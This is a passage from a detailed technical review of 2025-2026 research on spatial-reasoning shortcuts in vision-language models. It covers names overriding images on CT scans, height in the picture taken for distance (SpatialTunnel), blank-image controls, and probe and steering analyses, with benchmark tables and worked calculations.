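| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

These two scores are enough to estimate how GPT-4o did on consistent and counter items. Let $p$ be its accuracy, judged by the image, where image and anatomy agree, and $q$ its accuracy where they disagree. On a counter item, an answer that is wrong by the image is right by anatomy. If random flips and rotations make half the questions counter items, then

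$$\frac{p+q}{2} = 0.506 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p+(1-q)}{2} = 0.757$$

GPT-4o's accuracy works out to about 76% on consistent items and 25% on counter items, where the scan contradicted normal anatomy. It may have needed very little medical knowledge for some of these answers, because names such as "left kidney" already state the side.

When Wolf and colleagues examined each orientation separately, GPT-4o and Pixtral beat chance only in the two where left and right in the image matched left and right in anatomy. They describe the other orientations as at chance. The estimate above implies that left-right answers would be well below chance on reversed scans, so the two analyses don't fully agree. The analysis by orientation also includes questions about above and below, which may explain the difference.

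In another experiment, the researchers placed letters, numbers or coloured dots on the organs. When the questions gave both names and markers, GPT-4o scored about 60% and Pixtral about 55%. When the questions mentioned only the markers, as in "Is the letter A below the letter B?", GPT-4o scored more than 85% and Pixtral more than 75%. The models could compare positions in the same scans, but did so less accurately when the questions also named the organs.

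This is the clearest evidence from 2025 that object names can override visual information a model is able to detect, but it applies to only two of the four models. The other two, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, also did poorly with markers on a plain white background, so their failures on the scans may have had little to do with anatomy. Newer models have since replaced the ones that Wolf and colleagues tested, none of which was trained specifically on medical images. A CT slice is also harder to interpret than a photograph of shoes, which makes a model more likely to rely on learned associations.

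### Every object in every position

*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) removes the correlation by placing each object in each of the 81 cells of a 9-by-9 grid. The 72 objects combine four shapes, six colours and three kinds of surface, which gives 5,832 pictures. The model must choose which of nine regions, from "top left" to "bottom right", contains the object. Every object appears equally often in every region, so a baseline that uses only the object's category scores 11%. *CIVET* repeats the test with a zebra, a giraffe and an elephant cut from COCO photographs.

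| | Coloured shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 11% | 11% |
| CLIP | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 42% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 47% | 51% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 61% | 52% |
| Molmo-O 7B | 62% | 53% |

All four VLMs scored far higher than they could have by guessing positions from object names. Rizzoli and colleagues also mapped the answers for a yellow star, the object the models recognised best, and found that Qwen2-VL and Molmo rarely confused top with bottom or left with right. Many of their errors concerned the boundaries between regions. People also disagreed with the answer key about boundaries. They scored 73% on the star, largely because they used a narrower central column than the researchers had drawn.

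Relations between two objects were harder. The images showed a star and a triangle in all possible pairs of cells, and there were eight possible answers, so chance was 13%. Qwen2-VL scored 46% and the other VLMs scored between 24% and 38%.

These results are evidence against the idea that VLMs have no sense of layout and only guess. They fit the results for GPT-4o on marked scans, where the model could still compare positions after the names were removed. But a yellow star has no usual place in a photograph, so a model can beat chance only by using the picture. The animals are also a weak test of whether names override the image, because a zebra can be almost anywhere in a picture of open ground. A proper test would need to put objects such as shoes and ceiling lamps on the grid and compare results for usual and unusual positions.

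That comparison would need to check recognition. LLaVA-NeXT 13B named the shape correctly in almost every cell in the lower part of the grid, but its accuracy fell to 83% in one top corner and 90% in the other. The model could therefore answer wrongly about a shoe in a top corner because it failed to recognise the shoe, even if it had no expectation about where shoes belong.

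## May to July 2026: height in the picture taken for distance

The 2025 tests that withheld the image could not detect whether VLMs used height in the picture to judge distance. In May 2026, Min and colleagues looked for this shortcut by sorting existing depth questions by whether comparing heights would give the right answer. *Understanding Depth and Height Perception in Large Visual-Language Models* (Azad, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had already shown GPT-4V misjudging depth with simple coloured shapes, but the "height" in its title is how tall a stack of shapes is, not where something appears in the frame.

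### Sorting depth questions by height

Min and colleagues sort questions by comparing the vertical centres of two objects in the image. A question is a consistent item if the farther object's centre is higher and a counter item if it is lower. If the two centres differ by less than 5% of the image's height, the question is instead classed as ambiguous.

| Type of item | EmbSpatial-Bench | CV-Bench-3D |
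|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 976 (80.9%) | 363 (60.5%) |
| Counter | 129 (10.7%) | 65 (10.8%) |
| Ambiguous | 101 (8.4%) | 172 (28.7%) |

On CV-Bench-3D, where each question offers two objects, a predictor that always called the higher object farther and guessed on the ambiguous items would score about 75%. Two of the VLMs in the study, NVILA-Lite-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 69% and 70% on the same questions. The same calculation doesn't work for EmbSpatial-Bench. Its depth questions ask for the nearest or farthest of four objects, and an item can count as consistent even when the correct answer is neither the highest nor the lowest.

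Counter items can occur even when both objects stand on the same floor, because the rule compares the objects' centres, not their feet. Suppose the level camera from the earlier examples, 1.5 metres high with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, photographs a 2-metre wardrobe 4 metres away and a 40-centimetre stool 5 metres away. The wardrobe's centre appears 125 pixels below the middle of the image and the stool's 260 pixels below, so the nearer object is higher and the question is a counter item. The wardrobe's foot is still lower than the stool's, at 375 pixels below the middle compared with 300. A model that used the point where each object meets the floor, as the depth network MonoDepth did with cars, would therefore get this question right. The split detects reliance on the height of an object's centre in the image, but it can miss a model that relies on where the object meets the floor.

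### Accuracy on the two groups

Min and colleagues tested three small open models (Molmo-7B, NVILA-Lite-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B) and versions of each that they had trained further on spatial questions. For comparison, they added RoboRefer-2B, a model for robots with the same base as NVILA-Lite-2B, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B.

| | EmbSpatial-Bench, consistent | EmbSpatial-Bench, counter | CV-Bench-3D, consistent | CV-Bench-3D, counter |
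|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 976 | 129 | 363 | 65 |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Molmo-7B | 63.5% | 34.9% | 93.1% | 75.4% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0% | 27.1% | 74.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 75.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after 2 million spatial samples | 60.9% | 24.0% | 62.0% | 53.8% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0% | 59.7% | 98.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 98.1% | 90.8% |

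Every model did better on the consistent items. Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on 2 million spatial samples had the widest gap in the table, 36.9 points. It answered 31 of the 129 EmbSpatial-Bench counter items correctly (24.0%), which is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 32%. That range includes the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always chose by height should do much worse than guessing on these items, so this one probably also used other cues or made random errors. The CV-Bench-3D figures are less precise because a score near 50% on 65 items has a margin of error of about 12 points.

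Factors other than height can cause a gap on photographs. Farther objects usually look smaller as well as higher, and nearer ones can hide parts of them. Object names may contribute too. Brown's group found that a bookcase is never the nearer of the two objects in CV-Bench, so on some items a model could get the right answer from either the names or the heights.

Errors in the answer key would also produce a gap, even for a perfect model. Suppose 910 of 1,000 questions about pairs of objects are truly consistent and 90 are truly counter, and 3% of the key's answers are wrong. About 27 consistent items would be misclassified as counter, and about 3 counter items as consistent. The counter group would then have 114 items, 27 of them with the wrong answer in the key, so a perfect model would score 76% on it and over 99% on the consistent group.

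EmbSpatial-Bench may contain such errors. Du and colleagues judged an object's distance from the average depth inside the box around it, which for a chair with thin legs includes some of the wall behind. They checked the questions by hand and removed those with wrong relations, and people scored 90% on the test overall. An error rate of a few percent can't explain scores as low as 24% or 42% on the counter items, but it could explain a good part of RoboRefer's gap. A test with exact distances avoids this problem.

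### A tunnel that separates height from distance

Min and colleagues built such a test, SpatialTunnel, in the 3D graphics program Blender. The camera looks straight down the middle of a tunnel 2 metres wide and 2 metres high. Two objects, each a sphere or a cube, sit on the floor, walls or ceiling at fixed distances from the camera. Moving an object around the inside of the tunnel changes its place in the image but not its distance.

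The projection formula given earlier shows why this breaks the correlation. The camera is 1 metre from both the floor and the ceiling. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and, for illustration, one object at 4 metres and the other at 8, the positions are as follows:

| Nearer object | Farther object | Which is higher in the image | Type of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, 250 pixels below centre | Floor, 125 below | Farther | Consistent |
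| Floor, 250 below | Ceiling, 125 above | Farther | Consistent |
| Ceiling, 250 above | Floor, 125 below | Nearer | Counter |
| Ceiling, 250 above | Ceiling, 125 above | Nearer | Counter |

Turning any arrangement upside down changes it from consistent to counter, or vice versa, so a rule based on height is right half the time over the full set of arrangements. The tunnel looks equally natural either way up. Spheres and cubes have no usual place in a photograph, so the test doesn't measure whether a model guesses from an object's category.

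Each object took one of 16 positions around the tunnel, independently of the other, which gave 256 arrangements. The researchers rendered each arrangement 12 times with different colours, shapes, sizes and lighting, for a total of 3,072 images. The farther object's true size was always between 1.3 and 3 times that of the nearer one, so it did not necessarily look smaller.

Every image comes with four questions. One example from the dataset that Min and colleagues released is "Is the cyan cube closer to the camera than the green sphere?" The other three swap the two objects, replace "closer" with "farther", or do both. Two of the four correct answers are "yes" and two are "no", so a constant bias toward "yes" doesn't raise a model's average score.

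The main score uses probabilities instead of counting right answers. The researchers took the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply, $\ell_{\text{Yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{No}}$, and converted the difference into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}})}}$$

The score for a question is $p$ if the correct answer is "yes" and $1-p$ if it is "no". A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 60% every time would score 0.6, although it would make no mistakes if it always chose the more probable answer.

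| | Consistent | Counter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.565 | 0.487 | 0.078 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.504 | 0.471 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.776 | 0.360 | 0.416 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.816 | 0.770 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.948 | 0.880 | 0.068 |

The result for the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B is the clearest sign of the shortcut in the study. On the counter items, it gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one on average, so its answers followed the heights of the objects and it wasn't just failing to judge distance. The small gaps of Molmo and NVILA are weaker evidence, because both models scored close to 0.5 on everything, and a model that guesses at random has no gap either.

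The tunnel removes one correlation but leaves another. Because the objects sit on its inner surfaces, the nearer one usually appears farther from the centre of the image. In the table above, the nearer object is 250 pixels from the centre and the other is 125. This holds in every arrangement, even with objects in the corners, if the far object is more than about 1.4 times as distant as the near one. A model could therefore score well by choosing the object closer to the centre as the farther one. This is a sound use of perspective in a corridor, but a high score doesn't show that the model would judge distance equally well in a living room.

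### Whether more training widens the gap

Min and colleagues trained the three small models on spatial data, using mixtures of five existing datasets, most of them synthetic or from scanned indoor scenes, at four sizes from 80,000 to 2 million samples. They write in their abstract that the bias "intensifies under data scaling even as overall benchmark accuracy improves". Their results support this for some combinations of model and test but not in general. The table gives the gap between consistent and counter items in percentage points, with the SpatialTunnel scores multiplied by 100.

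| Test and model | No extra training | 80,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | 22.1 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| EmbSpatial-Bench, NVILA | 21.9 | 42.2 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.6 |
| EmbSpatial-Bench, Molmo | 28.6 | 31.1 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 25.8 |
| CV-Bench-3D, Qwen2.5-VL | 20.1 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| CV-Bench-3D, NVILA | 34.4 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 16.9 | 3.4 |
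| CV-Bench-3D, Molmo | 17.7 | 23.3 | 32.6 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| SpatialTunnel, Qwen2.5-VL | 41.6 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 20.2 | 29.5 |
| SpatialTunnel, NVILA | 3.3 | 12.4 | 26.7 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| SpatialTunnel, Molmo | 7.8 | 2.1 | 18.4 | 19.8 | 7.3 |

Between no extra training and 2 million samples, the gap widened in three of the nine rows and narrowed in six. Several of these changes are too small to mean much. The gaps on EmbSpatial-Bench have a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so NVILA's drop from 21.9 to 19.6 could be chance. Its rise to 42.2 after 80,000 samples is much too large to be chance. NVILA then got only 15.5% of the counter items right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that a little spatial training had taught it to rely more on height. Further training reversed the effect, and NVILA's accuracy on the counter items rose to 41.1%.

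The main evidence for the claim is Qwen2.5-VL, whose gap on EmbSpatial-Bench grew at every step after the first. But the training seems to have gone badly for this model. Its overall score on the CV-Bench depth questions fell from 70.3% to 58.5%, and its average on SpatialTunnel fell from 0.570 to 0.500, which is chance. The gap is also hard to interpret without the separate accuracies on consistent and counter items. On CV-Bench-3D, Qwen2.5-VL's gap narrowed mainly because its accuracy on the consistent items fell from 75.5% to 62.0%. NVILA's gap on the same test narrowed because the model improved, from 74.4% to 97.2% on the consistent items and from 40.0% to 93.8% on the counter items.

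The mix of datasets changed along with the amount of data. Up to 800,000 samples, each of the five datasets supplied a fifth of the mixture. At 2 million, the smallest had run out, so its share fell to 9%, while another dataset's share rose to 30%. The paper doesn't give the proportion of counter items in the training data. If the training data was as unbalanced as the tests, a model could have reduced its training errors by learning the shortcut, and a more balanced mixture of the same size might have had a different effect.

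In an early version of their project page, Min and colleagues wrote that the persistence of the bias at 2 million samples confirmed that it was "model-intrinsic, not a dataset artifact". In the later version, they qualified this with "largely". The gaps on SpatialTunnel support part of the claim. Because that test has no excess of consistent items, they show that the bias comes from the models and not from the choice of test questions. They don't show that it would persist with different training data.

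### Larger models and RoboRefer

On SpatialTunnel, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.880 on the counter items, against 0.360 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The models also differ in generation and training, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone. RoboRefer-2B did nearly as well as the larger Qwen model despite its small size. Its developers trained it on more than 20 million samples, some with measured depth for each pixel. Because it differs from the NVILA versions in both the amount and kind of training, Min and colleagues treat it as an illustration and do not attribute its results to any one factor.

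Both models still had large gaps on EmbSpatial-Bench, 31.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B and 27.3 for RoboRefer. RoboRefer's gap is wider than the 21.9 points of the untrained NVILA, although RoboRefer got more than twice as many of the counter items right. But on the two-object questions of CV-Bench-3D, Qwen3-VL-235B missed only 6 of the 65 counter items and RoboRefer missed 3. Choosing among four objects in a cluttered room, as EmbSpatial-Bench requires, is harder than comparing two, and a model is more likely to rely on height when the visual evidence is less clear.

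The researchers also tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't obtain word probabilities for these, so they counted correct yes-or-no answers and rescored the open models the same way.

| Share of correct answers on SpatialTunnel | All | Consistent | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.3% | 65.3% | 34.2% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B after 2 million spatial samples | 97.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
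| RoboRefer-2B | 91.9% | 95.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.9% | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.2, default | 61.3% | 67.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 95.3% | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 90.5% | 93.3% |

Enabling reasoning, which makes GPT-5.2 write out intermediate steps before it answers, raised its accuracy on the counter items from 55% to 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the counter items than on the consistent ones, so it showed no sign of the shortcut in this test. Both companies have since released newer models, which the published results don't cover and which may not have the gaps of a 3-billion-parameter model from 2025. The commercial models have no scores on the consistent and counter items in photographs, where even Qwen3-VL-235B had trouble.

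The scoring method changes the NVILA result. After 2 million samples, NVILA answered 97.7% of the questions correctly but scored only 0.812 by probability, because it often gave the right answer without much confidence. Its gap grew with training from 0.033 to 0.127 when scored by probability, but shrank from 9.1 points to 4.3 when scored by the number of correct answers.

### Swapping the question and comparing activations

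Min and colleagues also examined the open models' internal activations. If a model confuses height with distance, the change in its activations between "near" and "far" should resemble the change between "below" and "above". To measure these changes, they asked each question twice, swapping the objects the second time, as in "Is A to the left or right of B?" and "Is B to the left or right of A?" The swap reverses the correct answer while the picture stays the same.

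For each version they recorded $h$, the model's activations at the last token of the question, in a layer most of the way through the network. The difference is a vector that represents the effect of the swap:

$$\delta = h_{q_2} - h_{q_1}$$

What the two versions share, including most of the information about the picture, largely cancels out. For the four-option depth questions, the researchers first paired the correct object with one of the other three, chosen at random, and asked which of the two was nearer or farther.

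They then computed how consistent these differences were for each of three axes: left to right, below to above, and near to far. They reversed the sign of the vectors from one end of the axis, so that all $N$ of them should point the same way, and averaged the cosine of the angle between every pair:

$$\text{Coh} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\left(\tilde{\delta}^{(i)}, \tilde{\delta}^{(j)}\right)$$

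This is the axis coherence. It is 1 if swapping "near" and "far" always changes the activations in the same direction, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated.

The entanglement index compares the vertical axis with the distance axis. Let $\mu$ be the average difference vector for a relation. Then

$$E = \tfrac14\big[\cos(\mu_{\text{above}}, \mu_{\text{far}}) + \cos(\mu_{\text{below}}, \mu_{\text{close}}) - \cos(\mu_{\text{above}}, \mu_{\text{close}}) - \cos(\mu_{\text{below}}, \mu_{\text{far}})\big]$$

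In these models, the vectors for opposite relations point in almost exactly opposite directions, so all four terms contribute almost the same amount and $E$ is approximately the cosine of the angle between "above" and "far". A value of 0 means the two directions are at right angles, and a value of 0.55 means the angle is about 57 degrees.

| | Coherence, left-right | Coherence, vertical | Coherence, distance | Entanglement |
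|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.075 | 0.279 |
| Molmo-7B, 2 million | 0.239 | 0.574 | 0.112 | 0.474 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.323 | 0.289 | 0.052 | 0.539 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million | 0.241 | 0.553 | 0.104 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.367 | 0.293 | 0.043 | 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2 million | 0.485 | 0.586 | 0.052 | 0.472 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.649 | 0.830 | 0.182 | 0.362 |

Distance had the lowest coherence in every model. Spatial training roughly doubled the coherence of the vertical axis but raised distance coherence less, especially in Qwen2.5-VL. The two models whose distance coherence rose most, NVILA and Molmo, also improved on the counter items of EmbSpatial-Bench, while Qwen2.5-VL got worse. Distance coherence measured on SpatialTunnel also correlated with accuracy on the counter items in photographs, with rank correlations of 0.76 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.80 for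 CV-Bench-3D. Most of the models are versions of the same three, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

The entanglement index is harder to interpret. The original Molmo has the lowest value in the table, lower than RoboRefer's, but it got only 34.9% of the EmbSpatial-Bench counter items right, compared with 59.7% for RoboRefer. Training raised Molmo's index considerably but improved its accuracy on those items only slightly. Min and colleagues treat the index as a secondary signal, to be read together with distance coherence.

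A positive index can also arise without confusion. The photographs for this analysis came from EmbSpatial-Bench, where the farther object is usually higher in the picture. Swapping the names in a depth question therefore usually changes whether the first-named object is the higher one. If a model's activations represent this as well as distance, the average vector for "far" will contain some of the vector for "above", even if the model never uses height to judge distance. Using equal numbers of consistent and counter items would prevent this, but the paper doesn't describe doing so.

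The choice of layer adds some uncertainty. The researchers chose the layer partly because the index was at a stable, meaningful level there, so that the analysis would capture the entanglement. This criterion favours finding entanglement. The ranking of models by distance coherence hardly changed when the researchers varied the layers at random, but they report no similar check for the index. In Qwen3-VL-235B, the index varied between 0.3 and 0.7 across the upper layers.

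These are also correlations between activations and accuracy, so they don't show that the activations cause the answers. Later in 2026, Cui and colleagues changed the height information inside the vision encoder and found that the depth answers that matched the shortcut changed most. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) examined models that represent the correct depth order but answer wrongly.

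### Five objects and one cue at a time

In July 2026, a study from Canada appeared to find the opposite. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, reported that VLMs make little use of any depth cue, including height. Their test, Odd-One-Out Depth, has about 37,000 images and 147,000 questions. Each image shows five objects of the same kind on a level surface. Four are at the same distance, and the model has to say whether the fifth, the target, is closer or farther away.

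To isolate the cues, the researchers started from a view in which the target seems as far away as the other objects. The target is larger if farther away and smaller if nearer, so its size in the image does not indicate its distance. They then added one or two cues. Raising the camera makes farther objects appear higher, moving it sideways makes one object partly hide another, and moving the target along the line of sight changes its apparent size. They tested nine cues in all. The other six were familiar size, shadows, texture, haze, focus and converging lines.

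The 12 models scored between 47% and 56% overall, where guessing gives 50%. Liu and colleagues conclude that none performed above chance. Most were small open models, several of them from 2023 or 2024, and the two commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were low-cost versions. Depth Anything V2, a depth-estimation network, scored 85% with the help of exact outlines of the objects.

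The 12 models averaged only 53.7% on the images where height is the only cue, compared with 99.4% for Depth Anything V2. Height always gives the right answer on these images, so VLMs that relied heavily on it should have done well. GPT-4.1 mini was a large exception, scoring 72.3%, far above chance, although it scored 55.5% on the whole test.

A simple model makes the two studies comparable. Suppose that a VLM follows height on a share $q$ of the questions and that height has no influence on the rest of its answers. On SpatialTunnel, the gap between consistent and counter items is then equal to $q$. On the height-only images of Odd-One-Out Depth, the VLM is right whenever it follows height and half the time otherwise, so its accuracy is

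$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

and $q$ is twice the accuracy minus one. The estimates below use correct answers in both tests.

| Test | Model | Estimated share that follows height |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-One-Out Depth | Average of 12 models | 7% |
| Odd-One-Out Depth | Qwen2-VL-7B | 12% |
| Odd-One-Out Depth | InternVL2.5-4B | 17% |
| Odd-One-Out Depth | GPT-4.1 mini | 45% |
| SpatialTunnel | NVILA-Lite-2B | 9% |
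| SpatialTunnel | GPT-5.2, default | 12% |
| SpatialTunnel | Molmo-7B | 28% |
| SpatialTunnel | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31% |

The two ranges overlap, so the studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, some models hardly respond to height and others follow it on a substantial share of the questions. The studies also measure different things, since a model can make poor use of depth cues in general and still use height more than any other cue. In Odd-One-Out Depth, height and relative size helped the VLMs most.

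Models' default answers account for much of the rest. Liu and colleagues measured the difference between each model's accuracy on far targets and on near ones, which would be zero for an unbiased model. It ranged from about −0.7 to 0.2, and most models leaned towards "near". BLIP-2 gave that answer almost every time, and VILA-1.5 mostly chose whichever option came first. A model with either habit scores about 50% whatever the picture contains. Accuracy also depended more on the wording than on the cues, and changed a great deal depending on whether the question used "closer" and "farther", "front" and "rear", or "before" and "after". SpatialTunnel averages over four questions whose answers balance. This removes a constant preference for one word from the gap and makes a modest reliance on height easier to detect.

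The images differ too. In Odd-One-Out Depth, the model has to match a question about a red circle and some blue squares to five nearly identical objects. When the researchers gave the ground a visible texture, accuracy on the height images rose by 5 points, so some models may use height mainly when the surface under the objects is visible. The 12 models averaged 60.5% on a set of real photographs with several cues at once, where height, size and ground usually agree.

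The researchers gave five of the models worked examples, which for the height images included the reasoning that an object lower in the picture is probably closer. The average accuracy on those images stayed at 56%. Models that had learned to depend on height might be expected to benefit from this hint, so the result suggests that most of the five had not. However, the two studies had no models in common, so the open models of Min and colleagues might have done better on the height-only images.

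## June 2026: replacing the picture with a grey blank

Guessing from the names of the objects, unlike judging distance by height, doesn't require the picture, so that shortcut should still work when the picture is removed. Liao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The questions came from *ViewSpatial-Bench* (2025), which has more than 5,700 questions about images from COCO and from ScanNet, a collection of scanned rooms. Liao's group used the 1,773 that ask where one object is relative to another from the camera's point of view. They excluded questions whose correct answer combines two directions, leaving 1,047 whose answer lies on a single axis. For the main experiments, they reduced the four answer options to two, the opposite directions on that axis, in random order, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

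They asked each question once with its picture and once with a plain grey image of the same size. Nothing else changed.

| Axis | Questions | Real picture | Grey image | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right | 518 | 82.4% | 49.4% | Grounded |
| Up-down | 376 | 58.5% | 59.6% | Prior |
| Front-back | 153 | 31.4% | 45.1% | Inverted |

Over all 1,047 questions, the model scores 66% with the picture and 52% without it. On each of the three axes, it uses the picture either more or less than the moderate amount these totals suggest.

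### Grounded, prior and inverted

Liao and colleagues call an axis grounded if the model scores above chance with the picture and falls to chance without it. They call it a prior if the two scores are the same within the margin of error, and inverted if the model scores below chance with the picture and moves back towards chance without it.

The inverted verdict is the least intuitive. A model needs as much information to score 31% on a two-option question as to score 69%, because it has to tell the cases apart to be wrong so often. Ambiguous wording doesn't seem to cause the inversion, since accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 32.7% when the researchers replaced "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther".

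They suggest that the model learned a convention for front and back that conflicts with the one in the test. An answer key with the two labels reversed would produce the same pattern and make better models score lower. InternVL3's score did fall, from 38% to 31% to 28%, as its size grew from 2 to 14 billion parameters. On What'sUp, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5% on "in front of" and "behind". The inverted verdict therefore shows that something in the picture affects the answer, but not that the model misjudges distance in general.

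A grey rectangle is also unusual input, and that alone might change a model's answers. Liao and colleagues therefore tried four other replacements: a black image, random noise, the original picture with its patches scrambled, and a real photograph from another question on the same axis. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on questions where one answer is true and its accuracy on questions where the opposite answer is true.

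| | Left-right | Up-down | Front-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real picture | 82.6% | 69.8% | 31.6% |
| Grey | 50.7% | 70.3% | 46.3% |
| Black | 49.6% | 70.1% | 44.2% |
| Noise | 47.4% | 66.5% | 42.7% |
| Scrambled patches | 54.1% | 60.5% | 48.9% |
| Mismatched photograph | 50.7% | 68.6% | 45.7% |

The mismatched photograph is the most useful control because it is an ordinary picture of the wrong scene. It reduced left-right accuracy to chance but lowered up-down accuracy by only about one percentage point.

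Scrambling the image lowered the up-down score by 9 points. A model that ignored the image would have given the same answers, so something in the image must influence the up-down answers, even though the model scores no higher with the correct picture than with a grey one. Those two scores would also be equal if, for example, the picture corrected 30 answers and spoiled 30 others. Comparing the answers question by question would reveal this.

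### Fourteen models

Liao and colleagues repeated the test on 13 more models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Three of the 14 models scored close to 50% on left and right even with the picture, and the other 11 scored between 66% and 88%. They report the same left-right and up-down conclusions for every capable model as for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On front and back, six models scored clearly below chance. The other eight scored between 42% and 53%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on 153 questions.

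Some of the up-down scores are surprisingly high for a model that doesn't use the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B reached a balanced accuracy of 94.6% and InternVL3-14B reached 90%, while a model that always gave the same word would get 50%. If Qwen3-VL-8B does as well without the picture, the question's wording is nearly enough to predict the answer on this test, and the category shortcut is very strong. Otherwise, the verdict that this model doesn't use the picture is wrong. Its score with a grey image would show which is true, but the published table of all 14 models lists only scores with the real picture. Liao's group also mention that the picture contributes weakly to the up-down answers of InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

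### A probe and a steering gain that misled

Two standard methods had suggested that Qwen2.5-VL-7B represented the difference between up and down internally but failed to express it in its answers. The first was a linear probe, which the researchers trained at each layer on the model's activations at the last token before its answer. The best probe was right on 94.1% of the up-down questions, compared with 84.9% for left-right and 77.2% for front-back. Always predicting "below" would have scored only 69% on the up-down questions.

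The second method was steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. Liao and colleagues found the 64 neurons whose activity differed most between "above" and "below" questions, and amplified their combined signal in layers 20 to 24. This required setting one number, the strength, and no further training. Up-down accuracy rose from 58.5% to 79%, while left-right accuracy hardly changed. Amplifying the signal in layers 2 to 6 had no effect.

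The same steering raised accuracy by 19.1 points with a grey image and 20.5 with the real one, so nearly all of the gain came without any visual information. This is evidence against the interpretation that the earlier results together suggested, that steering releases hidden visual knowledge.

Liao's group conclude that the probe was reading the model's default to "above". That can't be the whole explanation, because a constant default can't indicate which answer is right. The activations at the last token depend on the entire question, including the object names, so a probe trained on correct answers can learn that rugs go with "below". It would then be a category-only baseline that gets the names from the activations. The activations may also contain information from the picture that the model doesn't use.

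Running the probe with blank images would distinguish these explanations. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group that built 3DSRBench) did this with computer-generated scenes in which the names don't reveal the relation. On questions that the models had answered wrongly, their probe recovered the true relation 99.8% of the time with the picture and 13.7% with a blank one, where chance is 25%, so it relied on the picture. An accuracy of 94% or 99.8% alone doesn't show where the information came from or whether the model uses it to answer.

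### Object names, a default, or both

The blank image leaves the question intact, so a model can still guess from the object names or fall back on its favourite word. Liao and colleagues infer a default to "above" from the two ways of scoring the same answers. Let $a$ be the share of true "above" questions that the model gets right, and $b$ the corresponding share for "below". With the real picture,

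$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 0.698 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.31a + 0.69b = 0.585$$

which gives about 99% for $a$ and 40% for $b$. The model therefore answered "above" to roughly 72% of the questions, although "above" was correct for only 31%. It clearly leans towards that word.

But a default alone can't explain the score. If a model always answered "above", or did so at random seven times in ten, regardless of the question, $a$ and $b$ would add up to 1 and balanced accuracy would be 50%. With the grey image, balanced accuracy was 70.3%. The same calculation for that condition gives about 98% for $a$ and 42% for $b$. So without a picture, the model answered "below" to about 42% of the questions where this was right and only about 2% of those where it was wrong.

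The model could only have got that information from the words of the question, most likely from the object names. The numbers fit a model that answers "below" when the names strongly suggest it and "above" otherwise. This is better evidence for the category-position shortcut than the description "default to above" implies. It is still indirect, because the shares come from rounded totals and some other pattern in the wording could explain the result.

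The calculation also explains the steering gain. After steering, with the real picture, $b$ is about 71% and $a$ is 96%. Steering mainly turned wrong "above" answers into correct "below" answers, which raises the score a lot because most correct answers on this test are "below". The unsteered model's score also depends on this imbalance. If 69% of the correct answers had been "above", its $a$ and $b$ would have given a score of 81% instead of 58.5%.

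Further checks with the grey image could measure the two habits separately:

| Change to the question | Default to "above" | Guess from the names |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two names | The word stays | The word reverses |
| Group the answers by pair of objects | "Above" equally common for every pair | "Above" common for lamp and table, rare for rug and table |
| Write "object A" and "object B" for the names | "Above" remains common | No basis for either answer |

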